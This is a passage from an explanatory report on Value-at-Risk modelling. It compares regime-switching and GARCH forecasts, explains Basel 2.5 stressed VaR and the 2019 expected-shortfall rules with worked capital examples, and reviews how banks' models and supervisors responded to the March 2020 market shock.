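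The test is easier than it looks because the sample leaves out Lehman Brothers and other companies that the crisis destroyed. All 426 companies in the sample belonged to the S&P 500 in November 2016 and had a long price history.

### Smaller tests with mixed results

Zhang, Yao and He (2015), in *Forecasting crude oil market volatility*, fitted their models to oil prices from 2001 to 2013 and tested them from January 2014 to April 2015. The estimation data included the 2008 crisis, and the test period included the oil-price fall of late 2014. The switching GARCH model forecast daily volatility better overall, but the plain single-regime GARCH model did better on VaR. A model can forecast volatility better on average and still do worse in the tail, because most days have no influence on a 99% quantile.

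*Does MRS-GARCH Outperforms the Single GARCH-Type Models for Forecasting?* also found single-regime models slightly better than regime-switching ones at forecasting a 95% VaR for the Brazilian share index between 2012 and 2017. The data start after 2008, so the models were neither fitted to that crisis nor tested on it. But when Panagiotidis, Papapanagiotou and Stengos compared 27 GARCH specifications on 292 cryptocurrencies, models with changing parameters beat traditional ones for a wide range of coins.

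Exception rates can mislead even when a study reports them as a success. Haidinger and Warnung (2012), in *Risk Measures in a Regime Switching Model Capturing Stylized Facts*, fitted a two-state model to German shares, German bonds, commodities and an index of expected share volatility. Their data ran from November 2005 to December 2009, and they counted exceptions for the share index over the same period, so the model had been fitted to data from the whole crisis. Its 95% VaR produced 29 exceptions in 999 days, where an accurate model would average 50. They took this as strong support, but their test rejects a model only for too many exceptions. Kupiec's test also rejects a model for too few, and its statistic here is 10.8, far above the cut-off of 3.84.

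Chaudhary reports a similar result for a three-state switching GARCH model of the euro–dollar exchange rate, tested from 2021 to the end of 2024. Losses exceeded the 99% VaR 0.54% of the time, about half as often as intended. He regards this as a useful safety margin, but the VaR was still inaccurate. He gives no exception rate for the single-regime model he compared it with, so the result provides little evidence about whether switching helped. The first estimation window included the 2020 pandemic, and the test period included the euro's fall to parity in 2022.

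Studies that introduce a new model tend to report that it performs best. *Markov Switching Smooth Transition GARCH Model* (2016) finds its own model best for one-day VaR on the S&P 500. *A dynamic factor semiparametric model for VaR and expected shortfall* (2026) finds its own model the most robust for Bitcoin at the 5% level, in a comparison that includes GARCH and extreme value methods in the style of McNeil and Frey. The second model has no hidden states, so its success is not evidence for regime-switching.

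### A direct test against a filtered method

In *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns*, Alswaidan, Jin and Varner (2026) compared switching models with a filtered bootstrap, which is closely related to filtered historical simulation, and with CAViaR, which models the quantile directly instead of forecasting the whole distribution. They estimated the models on data from January 2014 to January 2024 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and tested them on the 572 trading days up to April 2026. The estimation data included the pandemic crash of 2020 and the market fall of 2022.

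| Model | Exceptions, 99% VaR | Exceptions, 95% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 5.7 (1%) | 28.6 (5%) |
| Switching, 3 states, normal curves | 9 (1.57%) | 35 (6.12%) |
| Switching, 3 states, fat tails | 8 (1.40%) | 32 (5.59%) |
| Switching, 18 states, normal curves | 9 (1.57%) | 26 (4.55%) |
| Filtered bootstrap | 8 (1.40%) | 24 (4.20%) |
| CAViaR | 6 (1.05%) | 25 (4.37%) |

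None of these counts differs significantly from what an accurate model would produce. Over 572 days, Kupiec's test would reject a 99% VaR for too many exceptions only if there were eleven or more. On the stricter test of predictability, the three-state normal model did slightly better at 99%, with a p-value of 0.06 against 0.04 for the filtered bootstrap and 0.01 for CAViaR. The first two results fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off but barely differ. On this evidence, a bank could choose either of these two methods without losing much accuracy.

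### A regime that the model has never seen

The most serious objection to switching models is that they can only switch to a state they have already estimated, and volatility in a later period can be far higher than in any of those states. Caccia and Rémillard (2017), in *Option Pricing and Hedging for Discrete Time Autoregressive Hidden Markov Model*, fitted models to the S&P 500 in separate periods. The most volatile of three states had an annual volatility of about 19% in data from January 2004 to the start of January 2008, compared with about 56% for the most volatile state in data for 2008 and 2009.

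Suppose a bank had used the earlier model in late 2008, and the filter had correctly put the market in the model's worst state with complete certainty. That state's daily volatility was about 1.2%, so the 99% VaR would have been 2.8%. The model had no state as volatile as the real crisis, when daily volatility was about 3.5%, so losses would have exceeded the VaR on about 21% of days. That is almost as often as for a single-regime model when volatility triples.

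Alswaidan and colleagues found the same weakness when they moved the estimation window forward six times and tested each model on the period that followed. The VaR forecasts passed a joint test of the number and independence of exceptions in 19 of 24 cases. The failures were concentrated in the pandemic crash of 2020 and the start of the interest-rate rises in 2022, both of which came after the data used to fit those models. None of the rival models they used to simulate returns matched the distribution in these two periods either, so the problem is not limited to regime-switching models.

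Models can also fail when markets become calmer. Alswaidan and colleagues fitted a model to data from 1994–2004 and tested it on 2004–2006. Only 3–5% of its simulated return histories resembled the real one closely enough to pass, because the later years were calmer than any state the model had learned.

The usual response is to re-estimate the model regularly, which works when markets drift within a familiar range. Across 30 American stocks, refitting every quarter raised the median pass rate in the same kind of test from 69% to 85%. The refitted model still failed in 2020 and 2022, because refitting can account for a new regime only after that regime has produced data. Methods for detecting sudden breaks may identify a change sooner, but they still need data from the new regime to estimate its volatility.

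A bank could instead add a crisis state by hand, with a volatility taken from an older crisis or from judgement. The filter could then assign more probability to that state as markets became volatile. But the data used to fit the model would not determine the state's volatility or the chance of entering it, so the model would in effect be a stress test with an assumed probability.

A fair test of this problem must fit the model only to data from before the crisis. *Estimation and Inference for the Joint Autoregressive Quantile-Expected Shortfall Model* (2026) does this by fitting a model to the Dow Jones and Hang Seng indices up to May 2008 and forecasting expected shortfall for the rest of that year. It then repeats the exercise with data up to the end of 2019 and forecasts for early 2020. Its model has no hidden states, so the results don't show whether regime-switching would have helped.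 The GARCH benchmarks on American banks' results came closer to a true test of 2007 because their two-year windows initially contained no crisis, and they still had two to three times as many exceptions as they should have.

### Choosing the states and estimating them

The modeller must choose the number of states, and the appropriate number can vary with the data. Caccia and Rémillard chose the smallest number that passed a test of fit, which was three for both 2004–2008 and the crisis, and four for the recovery after 2010. Ardia and colleagues allowed only two states and suggest testing a third.

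The number of states may matter less for VaR than it seems. Alswaidan and colleagues could not tell models with three and six states apart by how well they predicted new data, and a model with eighteen did worse, so they kept three. Their 99% VaR had nine exceptions with either three or eighteen states. No such test can show whether the next crisis will need a state of its own, because it compares the models only on regimes that have already occurred.

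More states and more flexible distributions also mean more parameters to estimate. The two-state oil model of Zhang and colleagues had 11, and its advantage disappeared in monthly data, where they had only 156 observations. Haidinger and Warnung needed 38 parameters for their four markets. In the normal model of Alswaidan and colleagues, going from three states to eighteen raises the number from 12 to 342. Estimation is harder than these totals suggest, because the crisis state's parameters depend almost entirely on the few days that belong to it.

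Ardia and colleagues tested a partial remedy by averaging forecasts over many sets of parameters that fitted the data plausibly, instead of using only the best set. This improved forecasts of large losses, especially for stocks, and helped single-regime models more than switching ones. Averaging makes the forecast reflect uncertainty about the regimes in the data, but it cannot account for a regime that is absent from the data.

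### False alarms

A model that reacts overnight will sometimes give a false alarm. The worked example assumed that calm returns follow a normal curve, on which a 4% move is almost impossible. If they follow the fat-tailed Student's t distribution used earlier, with the same standard deviation of 1%, a move of at least 4% in either direction happens slightly more than once a year without any change of regime. After each such move, the model's estimated probability of a crisis would be about 89%.

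Giving each state a fat-tailed distribution reduces these false alarms, because large moves are then more probable in the calm state, but it also makes the model slower to detect a real crisis. The fat-tailed GARCH models had the same trade-off on the banks' data. No choice of distribution removes it, because a single large loss looks the same whether or not a crisis has begun.

Single-regime models can overreact too. Chaudhary fitted an ordinary GARCH model to the euro–dollar rate and found that it gave the latest shock a weight of 0.30, compared with a typical 0.05–0.10. He attributes the high weight to the model having to imitate regime changes by reacting strongly to single days. Ardia and colleagues also compared their most flexible switching model with a single-regime model designed to discount one-off jumps. The switching model was significantly better at forecasting the worst 1% of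 losses for stocks and indices, but not for currencies. Fast switching therefore doesn't necessarily make forecasts worse on average.

The problem is worse when a bank uses VaR as a limit. In the worked example, a bank at its limit would have to sell almost two thirds of its holdings the next day. If many banks used similar models, an accurate forecast of the new risk could set off widespread forced selling. The slow-moving VaR figures of 2008 probably did not cause selling of this kind.

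## How regulators changed the rules and what the changes did

Regulators can make banks hold capital as if a crisis had already started, whatever the forecast for tomorrow, and after 2008 they moved in this direction. Under the old rule, a bank with its own model calculated a ten-day 99% VaR from at least one year of data and held capital of at least three times the recent average. After a calm year, that average was low. In the invented market where volatility triples, the minimum capital set in the calm period equals just one correct ten-day VaR in the crisis, so the multiplier no longer provides any margin above VaR.

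The Basel Committee conceded in *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) that most banks' trading losses had significantly exceeded the minimum capital required for market risk. The revised rules became known as Basel 2.5 because they came between Basel II and Basel III. The Committee first wanted banks to comply by the end of 2010, then moved the date to the end of 2011 in *Adjustments to the Basel II market risk framework* (2010).

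### Stressed VaR

The main addition was stressed VaR, which is VaR for today's positions computed with market data from a past year of severe stress. The Basel Committee's final text, *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011), requires the data to come from a continuous twelve-month period relevant to the bank's portfolio. It gives 2007–2008 as an example that would suit many portfolios, but a bank must also consider other periods, and its supervisor must approve the choice.

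A bank that uses historical simulation therefore replays the days of the stress year instead of the most recent days. The positions, the 99% level and the ten-day horizon stay the same. The replay can mislead if the bank would have profited from that crisis, as a bank that had bet against shares would have in 2008. The Committee therefore suggests that banks consider replaying each market move in both directions.

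The capital requirement adds the stressed figure to the ordinary one:

capital = max(VaR, m₁ × average VaR) + max(sVaR, m₂ × average sVaR)

VaR and sVaR are the latest ordinary and stressed figures, and the averages cover the preceding sixty business days. The multipliers m₁ and m₂ are at least 3. Supervisors raise both by as much as 1 if losses exceed the ordinary VaR too often. They do not backtest stressed VaR, which does not forecast current losses.

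Suppose a bank's ten-day VaR has been steady at €10 million and its stressed VaR is €25 million. Under the old rule, it needed three times its VaR in capital, or €30 million. Basel 2.5 added three times the stressed VaR, or €75 million. This raised the requirement to €105 million, 3.5 times the old amount, for the same portfolio.

The Committee also made ordinary VaR react faster. Banks now had to update their market data at least once a month, rather than every three months. They could also give recent days more weight than before, provided this did not lower their capital. These changes suit a short-term forecast, but such a forecast cannot supply a buffer, so stressed VaR provides it.

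Other changes addressed risks that banks had left out of their models. A bank now had to justify omitting from VaR any factor it used to price its positions. It also had to satisfy its supervisor that any proxy, such as a share index used in place of a single share, had a good track record for the position it represented. A supervisor enforcing the proxy rule could have questioned UBS's use of corporate bond yields for super senior tranches.

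### Defaults, downgrades and securitised debt

Ten-day VaR barely reflects the risk that a borrower defaults. Suppose a bank holds one bond with a 1% chance of defaulting within a year. The chance that it defaults in any ten trading days is about 0.04%, far too small to affect the 99% quantile of losses, even if a default would wipe out 60% of the bond's value.

Basel 2.5 therefore added an incremental risk charge for defaults and downgrades, which banks calculate over one year at a 99.9% confidence level. For this single bond, the charge would be the full 60% loss, because the 1% chance of default is well above the 0.1% excluded at that level. The charge covers bonds and other credit products, but not securitizations.

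The Committee did not trust banks' models for securitised debt, so it generally applied fixed charges based on credit ratings, except for some trading in credit indices and similar products. Under the standardised table, the charge for repackaged securities such as CDOs was 3.2% of their value if they were rated AAA to AA−, and 52% if they were rated around BB.

For UBS's $50 billion of super senior tranches, three times the ten-day VaR is about $0.55 billion, using the corporate bond volatility assumed earlier. The 3.2% charge would have required almost three times as much, $1.6 billion, but UBS wrote down $21.7 billion. The new charge would have made the trade less profitable, but it still relied on the AAA rating. If rating agencies had then downgraded the tranches to BB, the charge would have jumped to $26 billion when the bank could neither sell them nor easily raise capital.

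### How much capital Basel 2.5 added

The Basel Committee tested its proposals on data from 43 banks in 10 countries. Its *Analysis of the trading book quantitative impact study* (2009) shows large increases in capital for market risk, which varied widely between banks. The table gives the changes.

| Change in the rules | Banks with data | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
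| Stressed VaR | 38 | +111% | +63% | 125 points | +7% to +695% |
| Default and downgrade charge | 25 | +103% | +60% | 131 points | −38% to +535% |
| Repackaged securities | 28 | +93% | +2% | 206 points | −65% to +904% |
| All changes | 43 | +224% | +102% | 288 points | −20% to +1,113% |

Capital for market risk more than tripled on average but only doubled at the median bank, because a few banks had very large increases. The charge for repackaged securities was the most uneven, since it was enormous at a few banks but hardly mattered at the typical one.

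Total capital requirements rose less, by an average of 11.5% and a median of 3.2%, because market risk made up only 7.3% of the average bank's total requirement. The true increase was probably larger, since the Committee counted missing data as zero and left out some securitised products. In June 2010 it estimated that capital for market risk would rise to three or four times its previous level at large international banks.

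Stressed VaR averaged 2.6 times ordinary VaR, which most banks had calculated at the end of 2006. If a bank had kept its 2006 VaR in a market as volatile as the stress year, and returns were normally distributed, its losses would have exceeded that VaR on about 19% of days. Losses at the five large American banks exceeded VaR less often, partly because their VaRs rose and fee income offset some losses.

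The ratio of stressed VaR to ordinary VaR ranged from 0.7 to 7. One bank's stressed VaR was lower than its ordinary VaR because of its holdings, so a crisis year for most banks is not necessarily a crisis year for every bank. The Committee also found no evidence that diversifying across markets reduced risk less in the stress year. The average benefit was almost the same as in ordinary VaR, though it varied greatly between banks.

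### Expected shortfall and the 2019 rules

After amending the old rules in Basel 2.5, the Committee adopted a full replacement, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in January 2016 and finalized it in January 2019. The FRTB's *Internal models approach* replaces both VaR charges with a single expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, which is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days or ten-day periods.

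For a normal distribution, this change alone makes almost no difference. The worst 2.5% of outcomes begin 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. With φ for the height of the normal curve, the average loss among them is

φ(1.96) / 0.025 = 0.0584 / 0.025 = 2.34 standard deviations

If returns are normally distributed, a 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, and replacing it with a 97.5% expected shortfall would raise the requirement by about half a per cent. Under the fat-tailed Student's t distribution used earlier, VaR is 2.65 standard deviations and expected shortfall is 2.82, so the requirement would rise by only 7%.

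Expected shortfall matters more when a position has rare, very large losses. If the sixth-worst day in the first section's example lost €1.9 million, raising the worst loss to €30 million would increase the average of the worst six from €2.5 million to €6.9 million but leave the historical VaR unchanged. This works only if the bank's data contain such a day, and UBS's data on corporate bonds contained nothing like the fall in its super senior tranches.

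The stress calibration has a much larger effect. A bank must look for the twelve months since 2007 that would have been worst for its current portfolio. Many of today's market factors have no data going back to 2007, so the bank searches with a reduced set that does. It then scales the result up:

ES = ES(reduced, stress) × ES(full, now) / ES(reduced, now)

Suppose the reduced set gives €20 million in the stress year and €7 million with current data, while the full set gives €8.4 million with current data. The bank then multiplies €20 million by 8.4 / 7, or 1.2, to get €24 million. This ratio cannot fall below 1, and it cannot exceed 1.33 because the reduced set must account for at least 75% of the full set's current figure.

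This scaling assumes that the omitted factors grow in proportion to the others in a crisis. Suppose a bank holds a bond and insurance on it, and the gap between their prices hardly moves in calm markets. Leaving that gap out of the reduced set barely changes the ratio, even if the gap would widen sharply in a crisis. The formula can therefore rely on data from calm markets to measure the kind of risk that VaR missed in 2008.

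The rules also replace the single ten-day horizon with longer ones for assets that are harder to sell. For a portfolio exposed to only one kind of factor, the effect is as follows:

| Market factor | Horizon | Multiple of the ten-day figure |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in large companies | 10 days | 1.0 |
| Shares in small companies | 20 days | 1.4 |
| Yield gaps on highly rated corporate bonds | 40 days | 2.0 |
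| Yield gaps on low-rated corporate bonds | 60 days | 2.4 |
| Other credit yield gaps | 120 days | 3.5 |

The longer horizons correct the assumption that a bank can sell assets quickly at an acceptable price. UBS had made this assumption about its cash reserve. Each multiple is the square root of one-tenth of the horizon in days.

At the same time, the Committee cut the minimum multiplier from 3 to 1.5. Suppose the bank in the worked example has normal returns and a stress year 2.5 times as volatile as the present. Its new requirement would be about €38 million if it held only large companies' shares and €92 million if it held only low-rated corporate bonds. Both are below the €105 million required under Basel 2.5, though the new rules add separate charges for defaults and for risk factors with too few prices. The reform requires relatively more capital for illiquid assets but does not always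 raise the total.

The Committee also limited how much low correlations can reduce a bank's measured risk. The bank calculates expected shortfall for the whole portfolio, then adds up the separate figures for shares, interest rates and other broad classes of risk, and uses the average of the two results. If shares and interest rates each have an expected shortfall of €10 million and are uncorrelated, the portfolio's figure is €14.1 million and the sum is €20 million, so the bank uses €17.1 million. This offers some protection if losses become more correlated than they were in the past.

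Two tests deal with missing or badly mapped risks. A risk factor needs a minimum number of real price observations each year, or the bank must apply a separate stress charge to it. Each trading desk must also pass a profit and loss attribution test, which compares the daily results implied by the risk model with those from the desk's full pricing models. This second test is close to the extra backtest Finger proposed in 2009.

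### Where adoption stands in December 2026

The Committee's members first agreed to apply the new rules by January 2022, then moved the deadline to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The European Commission gives these dates in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) and reports that Canada and Japan had put the rules into effect by mid-2024. The EU, the UK and the US had not yet done so.

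In the EU, the rules were due to become binding capital requirements on 1 January 2027, after two postponements. In June 2026 the Commission adopted adjustments for the first three years (*Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*), and the European Parliament and member governments had up to six months to object. Under the adjustments, banks start using the new calculations, but a bank whose requirement would rise can apply a multiplier that keeps it roughly at the level set by the old rules until the end of 2029. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) calls this a delay, though it postpones only the capital increases.

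The Commission also lowered the number of price observations a factor needs. It made the attribution test a monitoring tool with no direct effect on capital, because some desks had failed the test although their models were not necessarily at fault. This is plausible for a well-hedged desk, whose results are so small that minor pricing differences look large. But the EU has thereby suspended the direct capital effect of the test that most directly targets badly mapped positions.

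Wilkes (2026) reports in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission also plans permanent changes to keep EU banks competitive with American ones. Wilkes's later report, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (2026), suggests that the Commission will probably drop a discount for banks that use the standard formula.

In the UK, most of the final Basel standards apply from 1 January 2027, but the requirements for internal market risk models start on 1 January 2028, according to HM Treasury. Banks can keep their existing models until then, as A&O Shearman's *Draft Capital Requirements Regulation Market Risk Transitional Provision Regulations 2026* explains. The British regulator delayed the model rules because it did not know when other countries would act, and in June 2026 it consulted on further changes to them, according to Regulation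 Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026).

The US had no final rule in early December 2026. The three federal banking agencies issued a joint proposal on 19 March (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency [OCC], *Regulatory Capital*, 2026). It would replace VaR with expected shortfall for market risk, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (*Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*). The Federal Reserve had scheduled its vote for 10 December (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026). The agencies expect their whole set of proposals to reduce capital in the banking system modestly but leave it well above its pre-crisis level (OCC, 2026).

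Few banks have adopted the new internal models, even where they can. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already work under the new rules, both chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). The EU's temporary relief has done little to change banks' minds (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). The standardised approach uses risk weights and correlations that regulators fix in advance, so a calm year cannot lower the weights. However, the weights reflect a bank's positions less closely than a good model would.

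### Objections to the stress year

Stressed VaR can still underestimate losses if the next crisis is worse than the chosen one or hits different assets, and regime-switching models have the same weakness. But a past crisis is still a far better starting point than a calm year. Suppose daily volatility was 1% in the calm year and 3% in the stress year, and rises to 4.5% in the next crisis. Losses would then exceed a VaR fitted to the stress year on 6% of days, and one fitted to the calm year on 30%.

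Using data from a stress year cannot correct a model that maps positions to the wrong market factors, as the earlier calculation for UBS's tranches showed. Regulators relied on the separate capital charges for securitised debt and the checks on market factors to deal with that problem.

Banks also have some discretion in choosing the year. When two periods both look relevant, a bank has a reason to prefer the one that requires less capital. Basel 2.5 relied on the supervisor's approval to prevent this, while the 2019 rules require the bank to find the worst period for its portfolio. The 2019 standard is clearer, but the result still depends on which risk factors the bank puts in the reduced set.

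Adding ordinary and stressed VaR counts the same positions twice. Once a crisis fills the data window for ordinary VaR, both terms measure nearly the same thing, and their sum does not correspond to a loss with any stated probability. The sum is easier to defend as a practical way to raise capital requirements while keeping a current measure of risk. The 2019 rules largely remove the overlap by using one stressed measure.

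Finger extended his criticism of smoothed VaR to stressed VaR while it was still a proposal. The 2019 framework partly addresses this criticism by using VaR calibrated to the last twelve months of data for backtesting and a stressed measure for capital. A bank can therefore improve its short-term forecast without directly lowering the stressed figure. But the capital figure still comes from a short-horizon model, which Finger considered unsuitable for setting capital.

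### Comparing and checking the models

Banks' models can produce quite different risk estimates for the same portfolio, because regulators do not prescribe a method. Requiring a stress year reduces the differences that come from window length but leaves others, such as those that come from how banks represent complex positions. The final Basel III rules limit the effect of these differences with an output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets, the basis for its capital requirement, cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standardised approaches. European supervisors also run benchmarking exercises to compare banks' models. If most banks switch from their own models to the standardised approaches, the differences will mostly disappear, but errors in the regulators' risk weights will affect every bank at once.

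Critics of expected shortfall say that it is hard to estimate because it depends on the size of the rarest losses. At the levels in the rules, this is less of a problem than it sounds. An expected shortfall at 97.5% uses about six of 250 days, while a 99% VaR depends on the second or third worst. With one year of independent returns, large-sample formulas give these approximate standard errors:

| Distribution of returns | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall |
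|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 9% |
| Student's t, four degrees of freedom | 19% | 20% |

Value-at-risk and expected shortfall are about equally uncertain here, although expected shortfall becomes the harder of the two to estimate if the tails are even fatter. These figures are also calculated for a single market regime, and O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates were much less reliable during the crisis.

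Backtesting expected shortfall is a more serious difficulty, because counting exceptions is not enough. The supervisor must compare the average size of a few large losses with a forecast, and one unusual day can decide the result. The 2019 rules avoid this by counting exceptions to VaR at 97.5% and 99% instead. A desk must stop using its model if it has more than 30 exceptions at 97.5% or more than 12 at 99% in a year. An accurate model would average about six at 97.5% and two or three at 99%.

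These limits are generous. With normal returns, a desk whose volatility estimate is 28% too low would average only twelve exceptions to its 99% VaR. Counting exceptions also doesn't measure how far losses go beyond VaR, and regulators adopted expected shortfall because it does. Statisticians have developed tests that assess VaR and expected shortfall together, but no test on current losses can validate a figure fitted to a past crisis, because losses in calm times should almost never exceed it.

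### Does a fixed stress period reduce procyclicality?

The Basel Committee expected stressed VaR to make capital requirements less procyclical, and in relative terms it does. The next table continues the worked example. Ordinary ten-day VaR is €10 million in calm markets and rises to €25 million in a crisis as severe as the stress year, while the bank keeps the same positions. The last column adds the penalty for ten or more exceptions. All figures are in millions of euros.

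| Rule | Calm | Crisis | Crisis with exceptions penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 30 | 75 | 100 |
| Basel 2.5 | 105 | 150 | 200 |
| 2019 rules, large companies' shares | 38 | 38 | 50 |
| 2019 rules, low-rated corporate bonds | 92 | 92 | 123 |

Before any penalty, the capital requirement rises by 150% from its calm level under the old rule but by only 43% under Basel 2.5, because stressed VaR is already high before the crisis. The increase is €45 million under both rules, because Basel 2.5 keeps the old term for ordinary VaR. With the penalty, the increase is €70 million under the old rule and €95 million under Basel 2.5, where exceptions also raise the multiplier on stressed VaR.

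The 2019 rules do better. If a crisis is no worse than the stress year, the stressed measure does not rise, so only the penalty adds to the capital requirement. If the crisis is worse, it becomes the new stress year, and the requirement rises when banks can least afford it.

Even a constant capital requirement cannot prevent forced sales. If a bank holds only the minimum capital and loses a fifth of it, the bank must raise new capital or cut its positions by about a fifth, even though its measured risk per euro has not changed. Lenders may also demand more collateral, whatever the capital rule requires. To avoid forced sales, a bank needs a buffer of capital above the minimum, which it can use in a crisis. The Basel Committee (2009) planned such buffers alongside the new trading rules.

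### Stress tests and the leverage ratio

In a bank-wide stress test, supervisors specify a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling share and house prices, and calculate whether each bank would have enough capital left. They don't have to estimate the probability of a crisis. The test can cover losses on ordinary loans, which trading VaR leaves out, and events that have never happened. But supervisors still need models to estimate the losses, and the test is only as severe as its scenario. UBS also ran stress tests, but their scenarios drew on a calm period.

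The Federal Reserve changed its stress test in September 2026, partly to make capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). It will average results over two years and ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Kyle Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes the requirement steadier but slower to reflect new risk. If a bank's projected loss rises from 3% to 5% of assets, the averaged figure is 4% in the first year. Public comment can expose mistakes in the models, but it may also help banks find positions whose risk the test understates, much as VaR limits favoured assets that looked riskless.

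The leverage ratio needs even less information, because it compares a bank's capital with its total exposure and largely ignores how risky each asset appears. Under the Basel III minimum of 3%, UBS would have needed $1.5 billion of capital for its $50 billion of super senior tranches, whatever their rating or past volatility. That is a small fraction of the eventual loss, but the trade's margin was so thin that holding that much capital would have made it less attractive.

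The leverage ratio's main drawback is that it requires as much capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan of the same size. This gives a bank constrained by the ratio a reason to choose the riskier asset, so regulators use it as a backstop to risk-based rules. The US eased its version for the largest banks from April 2026 because it had too often been the binding limit and had discouraged low-risk business.

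## What later market shocks revealed about the new rules

Market shocks since 2011 have mostly tested Basel 2.5, because few of the affected banks had started using the 2019 rules. The hardest test came in March 2020, when Covid-19 shut down much of the world economy and the prices of shares, bonds and oil swung sharply.

### March 2020

Nine systemically important banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, according to Federal Reserve staff (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*). That is 6.3 per bank, ten times the 0.6 expected from an accurate 99% model over 62 trading days. The exceptions clustered again, jumping at the start of March and staying frequent until near the end of the month. If all of them had fallen in March, the average bank's losses would have exceeded VaR on 29% of that month's trading days. If returns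 were normally distributed, that rate would mean volatility was about four times the models' estimate.

*Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1* (2020) counts breaches at eight large American banks, ranging from eight at Wells Fargo to none at BNY Mellon. On some days, losses were more than four times VaR.

Over the whole quarter, the nine banks' exception rate was about 10%, as high as the rate at the worst of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied in the 2007–2008 crisis. The two rates are not fully comparable, because American banks now backtest VaR against the profit or loss on unchanged positions, so income from fees and new trades can no longer offset losses that would count as exceptions.

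Abboud and colleagues also tested simple models on a portfolio split equally between American shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. A GARCH model updated daily had six exceptions in the quarter, and historical simulation had nine. A GARCH model with week-old data and parameters from 2019 did worst, with eleven. A fast-reacting model therefore loses its advantage if the bank is slow to load new data.

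They suggest that the market's structure had changed, because the weight the GARCH model gave to the latest shock rose from 0.29 to 0.39 during March. This rise is weak evidence, since the later estimate has a standard error of 0.11. But the model with parameters fixed in 2019 had nine exceptions even with fresh data, which suggests that the old parameters no longer fitted.

Bank of America's VaR showed the familiar overshoot afterwards. The title of *Factoring in Covid turmoil amped Bank of America's VAR in Q3* indicates that it was still rising in the third quarter as the turmoil entered the bank's data. The bank had seven exceptions in the first quarter of 2020 and no more until the third quarter of 2021 (*Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches*). An accurate model would have only about a 4% chance of going five quarters without an exception.

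Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and collect collateral called margin from both, had similar trouble. According to the rating agency Fitch, cases of insufficient margin rose by 115% from the previous quarter and their total value rose by 450% (Hedgeweek, *Margin call disparity, breaches could drive clearinghouse scrutiny, says Fitch*). The average shortfall was therefore about two and a half times as large.

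### How well 2008 stood in for 2020

Before the pandemic, American banks almost always calculated stressed VaR from 2008 data. The table compares some of the market moves collected by Abboud and colleagues with those in the 2007–2009 crisis and in the "severely adverse" stress-test scenario that the Federal Reserve published in February 2020.

| Market factor | Worst day, early 2020 | 1-in-100 day, 2007–2009 | Largest move, early 2020 | Stress-test scenario |
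|---|---|---|---|---|
| American shares (S&P 500) | −12% | −6% | −34% | −26% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −0.21 points | −0.17 points | −1.34 points | −0.60 points |
| Extra yield on AAA municipal bonds | +0.52 points | +0.14 points | +2.15 points | +0.28 points |
| Commercial mortgage securities | −2.8% | −3.4% | −11.7% | −44% |

The first two columns exaggerate the contrast because they compare the worst day of 2020 with the 1-in-100 day of 2007–2009, which several other days in that period exceeded. Still, stressed VaR depends on the 1-in-100 day.

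The scenario was far too harsh on commercial mortgage securities, which resemble the assets that did the damage in 2008, and far too mild on the bonds of American states and cities. Its designers expected a crisis more like the one in 2008, so these errors did not come from relying on a calm year.

Some banks responded by moving their stress period to the latest twelve months, according to the Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021). Their stressed VaR rose during the crisis, although it was supposed to account for such a crisis in advance. Ordinary VaR rose too. At the eight large American banks, the capital charge based on it rose from $2.3 billion to $4 billion in one quarter, and JP Morgan's rose by 148% (*Covid tumult pushed VAR capital charges up 72% at US G-Sibs*, 2020).

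### Why supervisors eased the penalties

Exceptions would have raised the multiplier and pushed capital requirements up further. Several supervisors intervened because they feared that banks would respond by lending less and trading less with customers, which would deepen the downturn.

American regulators let banks keep their multipliers at the December 2019 level until the end of September 2020. They later excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March 2020. Abboud and colleagues estimate that the relief reduced the market-risk capital banks needed by $3.3 billion, or 9%.

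Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) let the multiplier rise but allowed banks to subtract the resulting increase in their capital requirement from their charge for "risks not in VaR". The PRA's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) gives the example of a bank that goes from four exceptions to seven. Its VaR-based requirement rises from 1,000 to 1,217, and the other charge falls from 400 to 183. The PRA ended this arrangement on 30 September 2020, after which banks had to apply to exclude exceptions that did not come from faults in their models (*Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions*, 2020).

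In April 2020 the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, also cut market-risk capital requirements to keep banks trading, by lowering the part of the multiplier that supervisors set themselves (ECB, 2020). Supervisors use this part to compensate for banks' possible underestimates of risk, according to the Maltese regulator's notice of the decision, *ECB Banking Supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk* (MFSA, 2020). Both the British and the European relief therefore reduced capital meant to cover risks the models missed. This was quick and convenient, but omitted risks had caused the largest losses of 2007–2008.

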